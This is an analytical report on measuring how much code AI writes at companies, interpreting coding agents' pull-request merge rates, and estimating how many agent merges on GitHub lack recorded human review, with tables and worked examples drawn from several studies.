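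Redwood also doubted that the share means much even when it is measured well, because AI makes low-value code very easy to produce. Suppose an engineer writes 100 useful lines a day, then has an AI add 900 more that nobody would previously have bothered to write. AI's share goes from zero to 90%, but the engineer may be getting only slightly more done. Redwood guessed that engineers at a company with a 90% share would be less than twice as productive as without AI. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, however, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR, which evaluates AI models, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The poll doesn't refute Redwood's guess, since it relied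 on people's impressions and concerned a newer model, but it suggests that "less than twice" may have been too low by then.

### Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta

Google has the longest series of figures, all from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. On an earnings call in October 2024, he said that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at Google. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* quotes the rest of the sentence, in which the code is "then reviewed and accepted by engineers". The headline of McKenna (2024), *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*, leaves out both the review and the word "new". Leaving out "new" is more serious because Google has been accumulating code since the 1990s, and a quarter of one period's additions is a tiny part of the total.

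In April 2026, Pichai said that 75% of Google's new code was AI-generated. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the share at 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives about 30% for 2025. Both may be right, since the share was rising during the year, but readers of one article would get a very different idea of the pace from readers of the other.

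The published numbers for Microsoft and Meta are even weaker. MobileSyrup (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put AI's share of the company's code at 20% to 30% in 2025. It also describes Meta's internal goals, which are not measurements.

| Company and date | Claim | What it counts | Engineers' review | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2024 | More than a quarter | New code, unit not stated | "Reviewed and accepted by engineers" | The Pragmatic Engineer |
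| Google, fall 2025 | 50% | New code, unit not stated | Not stated | Semafor |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code, unit not stated | "Approved by engineers" | Kanchwala |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | 20–30% | "Code", new or existing not stated | Not stated | MobileSyrup |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | 100% | One researcher's own code | Not stated | Nolan |
| Meta, late 2025 | 55% (goal) | "Agent-Assisted" code changes in some units | Not stated | MobileSyrup |
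| Meta, 2026 | 75% for 65% of engineers (goal) | Code written using AI in one unit | Not stated | MobileSyrup |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production | No share given | Anthropic |

Google is the only company in the table that attaches a statement about review to its number. The statement commits Google to the position that an engineer accepts AI-written code, but "accepts" may not mean the same thing in both years. In 2024, much AI coding consisted of an editor suggesting the next few lines and a developer pressing a key to accept them, which is a weaker check than a colleague reading the finished change before it merges. By April 2026, according to Semafor, Pichai was calling the work "truly agentic", with engineers supervising teams of AI agents, so approving the code could involve much larger changes. Pichai's wording leaves unclear whether the engineer who approves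 a change is a second person or the one who gave the agent its task.

Figures can become more definite as people repeat them. Nadella gave a range of 20% to 30% for Microsoft, but Nolan's article reports "about 30%". The claim is also more than a year and a half old, and the field changes quickly, so it is a poor guide to Microsoft today. It often appears beside a forecast by Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, that AI could write 95% of code by 2030, which is a prediction and not a measure of current use.

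OpenAI's entry comes from a researcher who posts under the name Roon and was answering a question about their own work, so it does not describe the whole company. Individual claims like this are easy to believe but useless for estimating the share of a company's code that AI writes. Cherny, for example, produced 22 pull requests on one day in January 2026, "each one 100% written by Claude", while the range for Anthropic as a whole was still 70% to 90%. The people who volunteer these numbers are also likely to be the heaviest users.

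Meta's goals are the easiest to misread. MobileSyrup describes a goal for 65% of the engineers in one unit to write 75% of their code with AI, while Semafor writes only that Meta "targets similar levels by midyear" to Google's 75%. If all the engineers wrote equal amounts of code and the other 35% used no AI, the unit could meet the goal MobileSyrup describes with an AI share of about 49%. The earlier goal counts "Agent-Assisted" changes, much like the last row of the invented example, where AI had a part in 70% of pull requests but wrote only 40%. A target can also change the behavior it measures, because engineers who know that management is counting may route trivial edits through an agent.

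Google may have stopped reporting the share of its code that AI writes. In October 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA...* (Fraga, 2026) reported Pichai as saying that the percentage was no longer relevant at the company, which now tracks productivity and quality instead. There is a good case for that change, and Redwood had made many of the same arguments a year earlier. But outsiders could at least follow the percentage over time, and they will find it harder to check a company's claims about "productivity" unless it publishes a definition.

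### Outside measurements

Estimates from outside these companies are much lower. DX, a firm that measures developers' work, used data that software tools record automatically to put AI's share of production code at 26.9% in early 2026. A study in *Science*, which Nolan describes, found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that US developers put on GitHub, and less in other countries. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

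| Source | AI share | What it covers | How it attributes code to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DX | 26.9% | Production code, early 2026 | Telemetry |
| *Science* study | About 29% | Python functions on GitHub, US developers | Estimate from public code |
| Sonar | 42% | Code that respondents contributed in 2025 | Respondents' own estimates |

Sonar's number is probably the highest because "significantly assisted" includes code that a person wrote with AI's help. The number is also an average of respondents' percentages, not a share of all code. Suppose one developer commits 9,000 lines, 90% of them from AI, and another commits 1,000 lines, 10% from AI. The average of the two percentages is 50%, but AI wrote 82% of the lines. If heavy users of AI also produce the most code, a survey average will understate AI's share of lines, which would offset some of the increase from the wider definition. Some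 of Sonar's respondents also managed developers and may not have known in detail who or what had written the code.

The *Science* study doesn't rely on people's memories, but it depends on inferring which functions AI wrote, and such detection is uncertain. It also covers only one programming language. Peer review takes months, so the code behind a study published in January 2026 must be older than that, although news reports tend to describe the result in the present tense.

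None of this contradicts Anthropic's 80% or Google's 75%. AI companies get the newest models first, and their engineers have good reason to use them, including to find faults before customers do. But the outside figures show that an AI company's number is a poor guide to how much code AI writes elsewhere. Redwood read Amodei's prediction as a forecast about Anthropic, but Amodei said only "the code". If he meant all professional software, DX's measurement almost a year later puts the true share at less than a third of what he predicted for the autumn of 2025.

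The outside figures are now out of date. The share of public pull requests marked as AI-authored rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, so AI's share of code across the industry has probably grown well past DX's 26.9%, though a share of pull requests can't show by how much.

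## Reading merge rates

The merge rate is the number of merged pull requests divided by the number in some stated set. For agent-authored pull requests, it is a poor guide to the quality of the code or to whether anyone checked it, because the choice of denominator, the way people use the agent and the habits of the project can each move the rate by more than ten percentage points.

### What to divide by

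Suppose an agent opened 150 pull requests in September. At the end of October, 50 are still open drafts and 10 are ready for review but awaiting a decision. People have merged 80 and closed 10 without merging.

| Denominator | Calculation | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 80 / 150 | 53% |
| Those ready for review | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Those closed, merged or not | 80 / 90 | 89% |

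Published figures use all of these denominators. Apache DevLake, a tool that measures engineering teams, divides by every pull request in the period, according to its *PR Merge Rate* help page. LogicStar divides by closed pull requests, arguing that an open one is either under review or forgotten, and so neither a success nor a failure. The PRarena chart that Willison reproduced has one line for all pull requests and another for those that are ready.

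The choice of denominator also changes the apparent gap between two agents. In LogicStar's undated counts, people had merged 62.5% of all pull requests opened by Copilot and 86.6% of those opened by Codex, a gap of 24 percentage points. Among closed pull requests only, the merge rates were 77.4% and 93.4%, a gap of 16 points.

An analyst should decide how to treat closed drafts before seeing the merge rate. If the team in the example closed 20 of its 50 drafts to tidy up, the rate over closed pull requests would drop from 89% to 73%, even though nobody's opinion of the code had changed. The analyst can count those drafts as rejected proposals or leave them out as abandoned working copies.

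Merge rates for recent pull requests are misleading whether the denominator is closed pull requests or all of them. People often merge an easy change within the hour and leave a doubtful one open for weeks. Most pull requests that close early are therefore merges, which makes the rate among closed ones too high. The rate among all pull requests is too low because many are still open. The remedy is to choose pull requests opened in a fixed period and wait a month or two before counting.

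A merge rate may fall because of a backlog. *PR Count increase as of May 2026* (2026), a post on the developer forum of the machine-learning library PyTorch, reports that submissions have risen sharply and that merges have not kept up. If a project that used to merge 80 of 100 pull requests a month now receives 200 and still has time to merge only 80, its rate over all pull requests falls from 80% to 40%, even if the code is as good as before. The rate over closed pull requests may hardly change, since the extra ones stay open.

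### Why agents' rates are not comparable

In October 2025, Willison found that people had merged 84.2% of the Codex pull requests he could identify, and 61.5% of Copilot's. LogicStar points out that Codex creates a pull request only after a person has approved the work, whereas Copilot opens a draft without that approval. The difference in merge rates therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Codex wrote much better code.

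Two equally capable agents can have very different merge rates if users screen one agent's work before opening pull requests. In a hypothetical case, the agents attempt the same 100 tasks, and each produces 60 changes worth merging. Users of the first agent privately discard 35 of its 40 bad changes and open 65 pull requests. The second agent opens a draft pull request for all 100 tasks. If projects then merge only the good changes, the merge rates are 92% and 60%. The private rejections never reach GitHub, so no choice of denominator can include them.

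More recent rates come from Amplifying's *Autonomy and trust* (2026), for June, and *Coding Agents Index* (2026), for November. Both cover what Amplifying calls a "settled window", chosen to include slow merges.

| Agent | Willison, October 2025 | Amplifying, June 2026 | Amplifying, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 84.2% | 91.5% | 91.2% |
| OpenAI Codex | 84.2% | 87.1% | 85.5% |
| Cursor | Not counted | 66.4% | 74.2% |
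| Devin | Not counted | 61.3% | 69.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 61.5% | 80.5% | 68.1% |
| Google Jules | 78.5% | 43.3% | 62.3% |

The merge rates for Claude Code and Codex have barely changed since June, but Copilot's has fallen 12 points and Jules's has risen 19. Changes in code quality probably don't explain swings that large in five months. Copilot's users may have changed, since its weekly pull requests fell from about 43,000 in early May to 12,025 in late October, according to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026). The rates in the October 2025 column may also have been calculated differently, because Willison divided by all pull requests and Amplifying does not specify how it treats drafts.

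A low merge rate may have little to do with the quality of the code. People merged only 33.1% of the pull requests from Vercel's agent, the lowest rate in Amplifying's list. But in a sample of 500 of them, 498 had titles about installing Vercel's own analytics or speed-measuring tools. Many owners who left those pull requests unmerged may not have wanted the tools.

### The task and the project

Agents also get different kinds of work. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 closed pull requests from the AIDev collection that had each drawn a review or comment from someone other than the creator. Projects merged 82.1% of the documentation changes but only 66.1% of the new features. Routine upkeep had the highest merge rate, at 84.0%, and attempts to make software run faster had the lowest, at 55.4%. More than half of Claude Code's pull requests in this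 set were new features, so its overall rate of 71.9% would probably have been higher with an easier mix of tasks.

Pinna and colleagues call the type of task a dominant factor in merge rates, but rates also differed between agents on the same type of task. On bug fixes, projects merged 83.0% of Codex's pull requests and 45.6% of Devin's. That 37-point gap is wider than the 29-point gap between the types of task with the highest and lowest merge rates. Few other differences between agents were as well supported. Of 64 comparisons between two agents on the same type of task, only six passed the study's strict statistical test, and five of those were on bug fixes. The tests also didn't account for some projects merging nearly every pull request.

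*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) accounts for differences in how readily projects merge pull requests. The study collected 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 popular Python projects, including 9,428 written by agents. Its statistical model gives each project its own baseline likelihood of merging a pull request, then estimates how often each agent's pull requests would be merged in a typical project. The raw rates below cover only projects with at least two pull requests from the agent in question, as the analysis required.

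| Agent | Raw merge rate | Estimate for a typical project |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 90.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Code | 79.1% | 84.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 70.3% | 59.6% |
| Cursor | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| Devin | 37.7% | 43.0% |

Codex leads on the raw rate, but Claude Code leads on the estimate. This can happen when one agent does most of its work in lenient projects. Suppose a lenient project merges 95% of agent X's pull requests and 97% of agent Y's, while a strict one merges 50% of X's and 60% of Y's. Each agent sends 1,000 pull requests. If X sends 900 to the lenient project and Y sends 300, with the rest going to the strict one, X's overall rate is 90.5% and Y's is 71.1%, although Y's rate is higher in both projects.

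Mazloomzadeh and colleagues read their estimates as a sign of Claude Code's "superior performance", which goes too far. The difference between Claude Code and Codex was not statistically significant, and the estimate for Claude Code rests on 191 pull requests from 22 projects. The model also leaves out the type of task, and it has no data on what users discarded in private. The results are stronger evidence that the raw ranking is unreliable than that the adjusted ranking is reliable.

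LogicStar observes that agents' merge rates drop considerably in projects with more stars, while people's rates are steadier. This helps to explain why studies disagree about whether agents do better than people. Across all of public GitHub, LogicStar's merge rates over closed pull requests are 93.4% for Codex and 80.3% for people. In the popular Python projects, the rates were about 85% for people and 77% for all agents together. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap, with projects merging 82.8% of 6,135 closed pull requests from people and 76.8% of 31,268 from agents.

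The fairest comparison with people holds the developer and the project constant. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched 567 closed pull requests made with Claude Code in 157 projects with 567 that the same developers had made in the same projects without it. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. The developer's standing and the project's strictness can't explain that gap, but differences in the tasks might, since the Claude Code group had four times the share of work on tests. The data are also old, as the Claude Code pull requests all date from the tool's first ten weeks, in early 2025.

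### Why people merge or close agents' work

A merge rate counts every closed, unmerged pull request as the same kind of failure. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) checks whether that is fair. The researchers started with 11,048 closed agent pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars and dropped those without human comments, which left 9,799. Two people then read and independently classified each pull request in a sample of 717.

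Of the 353 rejected pull requests in the sample, only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work, going stale, or being only tests that nobody meant to merge. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection, often because someone closed them without comment.

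Combining these proportions with each agent's merge rate in the full set gives a rough breakdown of what happened to pull requests from Codex and Devin.

| Outcome | OpenAI Codex | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 71% | 54% |
| Closed after a clear agent failure | 14% | 11% |
| Closed for a workflow reason | 5% | 21% |
| Closed with no visible reason | 10% | 14% |

Devin's merge rate is 17 points lower than Codex's, but its share of clear failures is no higher. Workflow reasons account for nearly the whole gap. Even if every unexplained closure were a failure, the two agents' failure rates would be 24% and 25%. These estimates come from 113 rejected Codex pull requests and 153 from Devin, so a difference of a few points means little. Still, the breakdown weakens the case that Devin's lower merge rate reflects worse code.

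Other research mostly agrees. In a survey of earlier work, Farrag reports that Ehsani and colleagues (2026) annotated rejected agent pull requests by hand and found that most were abandoned by reviewers, were duplicates, or failed builds or tests. Farrag also cites a study in which the main cause of rejection was code that didn't work. But that study looked only at rejected pull requests with review comments, and reviewers are less likely to comment on duplicates or proposals they have forgotten.

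Merged pull requests are just as mixed a group. Of the 364 that Peralta and colleagues read, 79.1% were merged with no visible round of feedback and no commits from a reviewer. In 15.4%, a reviewer had either asked for changes or made them. This happened in 29 of 49 merged pull requests from Copilot, but only 1 of 167 from Codex. Codex users may have asked for their changes before the pull request existed, so this contrast could come from the same difference in workflow as the gap in merge rates.

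Watanabe and colleagues report that 54.9% of merged Claude Code pull requests went in unmodified. This seems to conflict with the figure from Peralta and colleagues, who looked only for a reviewer's influence, because Watanabe and colleagues counted any revision made after the pull request was opened, including by the developer who submitted it. Their percentage also leaves out pull requests that were never merged. Of all 567, 46% were merged unmodified. The same developers' other work was revised about as often, with 58.5% going in unmodified, so revision isn't a special sign of distrust in AI.

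### What a merge rate can say about review

A high merge rate could mean that the code is good or that nobody reviewed it. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 from people and found that the agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. That result doesn't show whether anyone had read the changes. In the Kiln project, maintainers merged a narrow Codex change to the test setup within about a day. It had passed all 14 automated checks, and there was no recorded human discussion of it.

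Low merge rates are no more informative, because both close attention and neglect can lower them. Peralta and colleagues describe a Copilot pull request to Microsoft's Aspire project that people discussed at length and then closed without merging. The 1,249 pull requests that they removed for having no human comments had a merge rate of 48%, against 63% for the rest. Copilot and Jules have similar merge rates in Amplifying's November figures, but Amplifying found a human reviewer on 80.5% of Copilot's merged pull requests in larger projects and on 12.5% of Jules's.

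Amplifying warns that its merge rates include work that developers merged themselves in projects they run alone, so the rates measure "landed work, not independent review". It also interprets a high merge rate with little review as meaning that the agent merges its own work. This inference is weaker, because a developer may have merged the work without leaving a review.

Analysts who have review data can make the merge rate more useful by calculating it separately for pull requests with and without a recorded human review. Suppose projects A and B each receive 100 pull requests and merge 90, for a merge rate of 90%. Reviewers in A read all 100 and reject 10. Reviewers in B read only the 20 that look risky, reject 10 of those, and merge the other 80 unread. A's merge rate for reviewed pull requests is still 90%, while B's is 50% for reviewed pull requests and 100% for the rest.

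## Counting merges with no recorded human review

The share of merges counted as unreviewed can vary widely with what counts as a review and whose reviews count. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied merged pull requests in 2,860 public repositories. Its results can support a figure of 12%, 35% or 75% for the share of agents' merged pull requests that had no human review, depending on the definition, the period and the way of averaging.

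### Sorting the merges

1. Take the pull requests with a date in `merged_at` in a fixed period, and separate those with an agent marker from the rest.
2. Remove the ones that dependency bots opened. In a sample of the 600 newest public pull requests in August 2026, Amplifying found that 19% came from such bots and 21% from agents. If the bots stay in the comparison group, people's work will probably look less reviewed than it is, because many teams merge routine updates without comment.
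3. Collect the reviews, the comments on particular lines and the comments in the general conversation, which GitHub lists separately.
4. Clean the reviewer accounts. GitHub labels many automated accounts as bots, but some run under ordinary user accounts.
5. Put each merge in the first row of the table below that fits.

| Group | Who left a review or comment |
|---|---|
| Recorded human review | At least one person other than the author |
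| Author alone | The author, with or without bots, but no other person |
| Bot-only review | Only automated accounts |
| No review | Nobody |

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* shows how the fourth step can be done. The researchers flagged accounts that GitHub lists as users if they had roughly ten or more interactions and names containing terms such as "ci" or "automation". They checked each flagged account by hand and removed comments wrongly counted as human, 588 on agents' pull requests and 539 on people's.

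Suppose a company merged 130 pull requests in September. Dependabot opened 30 of them and agents wrote the other 100. Of those 100, 32 have a comment from a user account other than the author's. On 12 of the 32, the only such account is `build-helper`, which posts test results. That leaves 20 with a recorded human review.

| Group | One-person repositories | Team repositories | All |
|---|---|---|---|
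| Recorded human review | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Author alone | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Bot-only review | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| No review | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

So 80% of the agents' merges have no recorded human review. The figure would have been 68% if the analyst had skipped the cleaning. If the analyst had left Dependabot in and nobody had commented on its updates, it would have been 110 of 130, or 85%.

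### One-person projects

In the example, every merge in a one-person repository lacks a recorded human review, because the repository has no second person to leave one. In the team repositories, the share is 40 of 60, or 67%. The team figure is more useful for judging whether people have stopped reviewing, since it covers only merges that a colleague could have reviewed. If the one-person repositories merged 140 pull requests the next month instead of 40, the overall share would rise from 80% to 90% even if nothing changed in the team repositories.

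The best way to classify a repository is by how many people merged changes or committed code to it in, say, the previous six months. Counting reviewers instead would be circular, because a team whose members never review each other's work would count as one person and drop out of the team figure. Amplifying uses a simpler filter, calling a repository "significant" if an organisation owns it or it has at least ten stars. That removes many hobby projects, but a developer working alone can set up an organisation account or attract ten stars.

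Help Net Security reports that small teams relied most on a single person to handle agents' pull requests, while larger teams shared the work more often. It adds that small teams with more than 30 of these pull requests in three months hadn't spread the reviewing more widely.

### Definitions from two security standards

Two widely used security standards also define review, and they would classify some agent merges differently. Scorecard, an automated tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), rates projects on their security practices. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of requirements for protecting software against tampering.

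As documented in May 2024, Scorecard's code-review check covers roughly the last 30 commits. It counts a change as reviewed if someone approved it on GitHub or if different accounts committed and merged it ("implicit review"). Reviews by AI don't count, because they give no assurance that a second person understands the change. The score is a poor basis for estimating the share of changes that were unreviewed. One unreviewed change by a person lowers it by seven points out of ten and two lower it to zero, so a project with two such changes scores the same as one with thirty. Unreviewed changes by bots lower the score by only three points.

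Implicit review is reasonable when both accounts belong to people, since a colleague who merges a change has at least decided to accept it. It works badly for agents. If Copilot commits a change and Ana, the developer who gave it the task, merges it without reading it, the change can count as reviewed because the accounts differ. The same unread merge would instead count as unreviewed if she ran an agent on her laptop and committed its work under her own name.

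SLSA's *Source* requirements are stricter. At Level 4, the highest, two "trusted persons", who must be human, have to agree to every change. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. When an agent submits a change from its own account, the uploader doesn't count, so two people have to review the change and approve the final version. An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot" such as Dependabot, but only if nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that writes whatever one developer asks for is hard to fit into that exemption.

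| What happened | Recorded human review | Passes Scorecard's check | Meets SLSA's two-person rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot opens the pull request; Ana merges it without comment | No | Yes | No |
| Ana opens her agent's work under her name and merges it without comment | No | No | No |
| Copilot opens the pull request; Ana comments and merges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ana opens her agent's work; Ben approves it; Ana merges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
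| The same, but the agent adds a commit after Ben's approval | Yes | Yes | No |

In the third row, Ana's comment counts as a human review only because Copilot has its own account. To reduce this problem, an analyst can flag merges where the only person involved is the one who gave the agent its task, and report the result with and without those merges.

### The headline figure and the matched figure

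*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* sorted 33,596 agent pull requests from projects with at least 100 stars. It also compared agents' and people's pull requests in repositories where its data included both. The counts include unmerged pull requests, so they can't show what share of merges lacked review.

| | Agents, all repositories | Agents, matched repositories | People, same repositories |
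|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Any human review | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts because its text misprints one share. The text gives the share of reviewed pull requests that were reviewed by both people and AI as 40.34%, but 4,034 of 12,975 is 31.09%.

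In the matched columns, a person reviewed 2,896 of the 9,616 agent pull requests and 1,718 of the 5,574 human ones, a gap of 0.7 percentage points that could easily be chance. A headline based on the first column, such as "people review only 16% of AI's code", would suggest that projects let agents' work through more easily than people's, which the matched columns don't support.

The two results differ because agents do much of their work in projects where people leave few reviews. Subtracting the matched repositories from the total leaves 23,980 agent pull requests, of which people reviewed 2,454, or 10%. The review rate for agents' work was three times as high in the matched repositories. The headline figure is the share of agents' work in popular projects that has a recorded human review. The matched comparison is a test of whether the same projects treat agents and people differently.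 The researchers had no human pull requests from the remaining repositories, so it's impossible to tell from these data whether people's work there is reviewed more often than agents' work.

The near-equality in the matched repositories may also be misleading, because the study classed every pull request without a written comment as unreviewed and so missed people who approved a change without commenting. If people approve colleagues' work this way more often than they approve agents' work, the method would hide a real difference. The researchers also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and many of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to the agent.

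### Studies of merged pull requests

Counting only merged pull requests can change the share that had no human review, because merge rates vary with the type of review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) analysed 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. At those rates, if a project received 100 of each, AI-only review would account for half of its pull requests but about 40% of its merges.

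In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) counted merged pull requests with no comment or review from any person except the one who opened them. They used the popular projects in AIDev and also collected pull requests written by people from the same projects and months.

| Merged pull requests | Number | No comment or review from another person |
|---|---|---|
| Agent work from a bot account | 4,751 | 1.7% |
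| Agent work from a person's account | 19,263 | 79.0% |
| People's work with no agent identified | 140,042 | 19.8% |

Overall, 64% of the agents' merges had no outside human involvement, compared with 20% of people's. This seems to contradict the matched comparison, which found similar rates for agents and people, although both studies draw on AIDev. Approvals without a written comment probably explain much of the difference. Gao and colleagues counted reviews as well as comments, and found outside involvement in 80% of people's merges. The matched comparison required a written comment and found human review on only 31% of people's pull requests. The samples also differ, so approvals may not explain the whole gap, but an analyst who has approval data should use it.

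The gap between 1.7% and 79.0% among the agents' pull requests is partly due to which account opened them. A comment from the developer who assigned the task counts as outside involvement only if a bot account opened the pull request. The workflow differences that affect agents' merge rates probably contribute too.

Gao and colleagues also found that newcomers' work got the least scrutiny, though one would expect it to get the most. Among agent work submitted under a person's name, 87% of the merged pull requests from people with no earlier code in the project had no outside involvement, compared with 61% for the half of established contributors who owned the most code. The researchers suggest that agents mostly take on easy tasks, but they didn't check this. They also didn't match different usernames belonging to the same person, so some of these newcomers may be regular developers with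 a second account.

Agarwal and colleagues sampled repositories with at least ten stars that had pull requests from both agents and people. They calculated the shares for each project and then averaged across projects, so that a few huge projects wouldn't dominate the average.

| People involved in the review of a merge | Agents' work | People's work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
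| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

For agents' work, "the author" here means the developer who used the agent. By that definition, 75% of agents' merges had no review by a second person, compared with 52% of people's. If the agent is instead treated as the author and the developer as an independent reviewer, only 35% of agents' merges lacked an independent review, a smaller share than for people's merges. Agarwal and colleagues consider both definitions defensible.

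An analyst should count the developer who wrote the agent's instructions when measuring whether any person was involved, but not when measuring whether someone independent checked the change, because that developer is likely to share any misunderstanding in the instructions. Either way, the analyst should treat the developer the same whether the agent used its own account or the developer's.

The 12% comes from a monthly trend. Agarwal and colleagues pooled all the merges in each month and found that the share of agents' merges with no human involvement fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the 14% for people's merges. Pooling gives more weight to projects with many merges, and the 12% covers only the end of the period, whereas the 35% gives every project equal weight and includes the early months.

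This decline is good evidence that people now take part on GitHub in more of the agents' merges. It is much weaker evidence that colleagues are checking them, because a comment from the developer who used the agent also removes a merge from the count. Among merges with some human involvement, the proportion of projects where only the author ever took part fell far less. Most of the improvement seems to come from developers leaving a record on work they had delegated to agents.

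Unreviewed merges were also concentrated in certain projects. In most months the median project had almost none, but in May 2025 about a third of the projects with agent merges merged all of them without human review. That share had fallen to 13% by February 2026. In projects that merged some work without review, people left 69% of agents' changes to tests unreviewed, but only 25% of their bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues think projects choose what to review by how risky it seems. That would be sensible, although a bad test can let later faults through.

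### Review rates by agent

Amplifying's *Autonomy* page gives rates for individual agents. Amplifying counts a merged pull request as human-reviewed only if a reviewer who is neither a bot nor the author appears on it. In significant repositories, 44.3% of 230 merges between 7 May and 5 June 2026 had no such reviewer. In the next published sample, from 16 July to 14 August, the share was 54.5% of 268 merges.

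| Agent | No human reviewer, significant repositories, May–June | Same, July–August | All repositories, July–August |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 21.7% | 20.5% | 33.3% |
| Cursor | 12.5% | 29.3% | 60.0% |
| Claude Code | 66.7% | 55.6% | 68.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 61.3% | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| Devin | 58.3% | 68.0% | 86.7% |
| Google Jules | 62.5% | Withheld | 81.6% |
| ZCode | Not listed | 86.7% | 85.8% |

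The ten-point rise in the overall share doesn't prove that review got worse over the summer. Each overall figure has a margin of error of about six points, so the true rise could be small. The second sample also adds ZCode, which has the highest share in significant repositories. The changes for individual agents are even less certain, because Amplifying examines at most 120 merges per agent and only some of those come from significant repositories.

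The differences between agents are large enough to take more seriously, but they don't show that Copilot's users are the most careful. Copilot opens pull requests from a bot account, so its users can count as non-author reviewers, while Claude Code users who open pull requests themselves can't.

Amplifying's samples are about the same size for each agent, so a simple average across the table would give Devin as much weight as Claude Code, which opened 65 times as many pull requests a week in August. Weighting the all-repository rates by those weekly counts, excluding ZCode, suggests that about 70% of agents' merges on public GitHub had no human reviewer. This estimate is rough because the samples are small and the weights are based on pull requests opened, not merged. It also includes developers working alone, so it isn't the share of merges that teams failed to review.

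Amplifying also uses GitHub's search to publish a weekly count of merged pull requests with no recorded review. Anyone can run a similar search with `is:pr is:merged review:none`. The count is quick to get but treats a bot's review like a person's, so it can't show how often people review code. A team that turns on an AI reviewer for every pull request could cut this count from thousands to almost zero without anyone reading more code.

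### AI reviewing AI

That possibility matters more as AI review spreads. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found an AI review on 248,641 of the 2,830,284 agent pull requests they identified, or 8.8%. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269. Some received both kinds of review. Copilot reviewed its own work in 166,442 cases, about two-thirds of the AI-reviewed pull requests. The researchers found fewer than 100 cases of the practice in the first quarter of 2025 and about 80,000 in the third.

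The 8.8% counts agents' pull requests that had a recognised AI review, whether or not a person also reviewed them, because the researchers collected no human reviews. AI may also have reviewed some of the other 91.2%, since the study could recognise only reviewers with a known signature. In the popular projects described above, 11,659 agent pull requests had an AI review, and a person had also reviewed 4,034 (35%) of them. AI review was about four times as common in those projects, at 35% of agents' pull requests. Popular projects may be more likely to install review tools, but the two studies also cover different periods and identify agents differently.

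Where the timestamps were complete, the median wait for the first AI review was 1.2 minutes when different products wrote and reviewed the code, and 4.7 minutes when the same product did both. Unless analysts remove bots, "time to first review" will mostly measure how quickly software responds.

### What a missing record cannot show

People can inspect a change without leaving a record on GitHub, for example by reading it during the coding session, going through it on a call or discussing it in the team's chat.

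In the worked example, 80 of 100 merges had no recorded human review. If people had inspected 20 of those 80 elsewhere, the share that nobody inspected would be 60%. If they had inspected all 80, the share would be zero. The GitHub record would look the same in both cases.

An organisation can narrow the range by investigating a random sample of the merges without a record. Suppose it asks the developers about 40 of the 80, and in 10 cases chat messages or session logs support their claim that they inspected the code. This suggests that developers inspected about 20 of the 80, which leaves an estimated 60% of all merges uninspected, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 68%. The organisation should ask soon after the merge and look for supporting evidence, because people forget and few like to admit that they merged code unread. Even a session log may show only that the code was on the screen.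 Outside researchers usually have neither the logs nor the chat, so they can only publish the share without a record and label it as such.

The 80% isn't a firm upper limit either. Some of the 20 recorded reviews may come from people who approved the change without reading it, or from agents using people's accounts. If five did, and nobody had inspected the 80 merges without a recorded review elsewhere, then no person would have examined 85% of the merges.

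## Telling a substantive review from a rubber stamp

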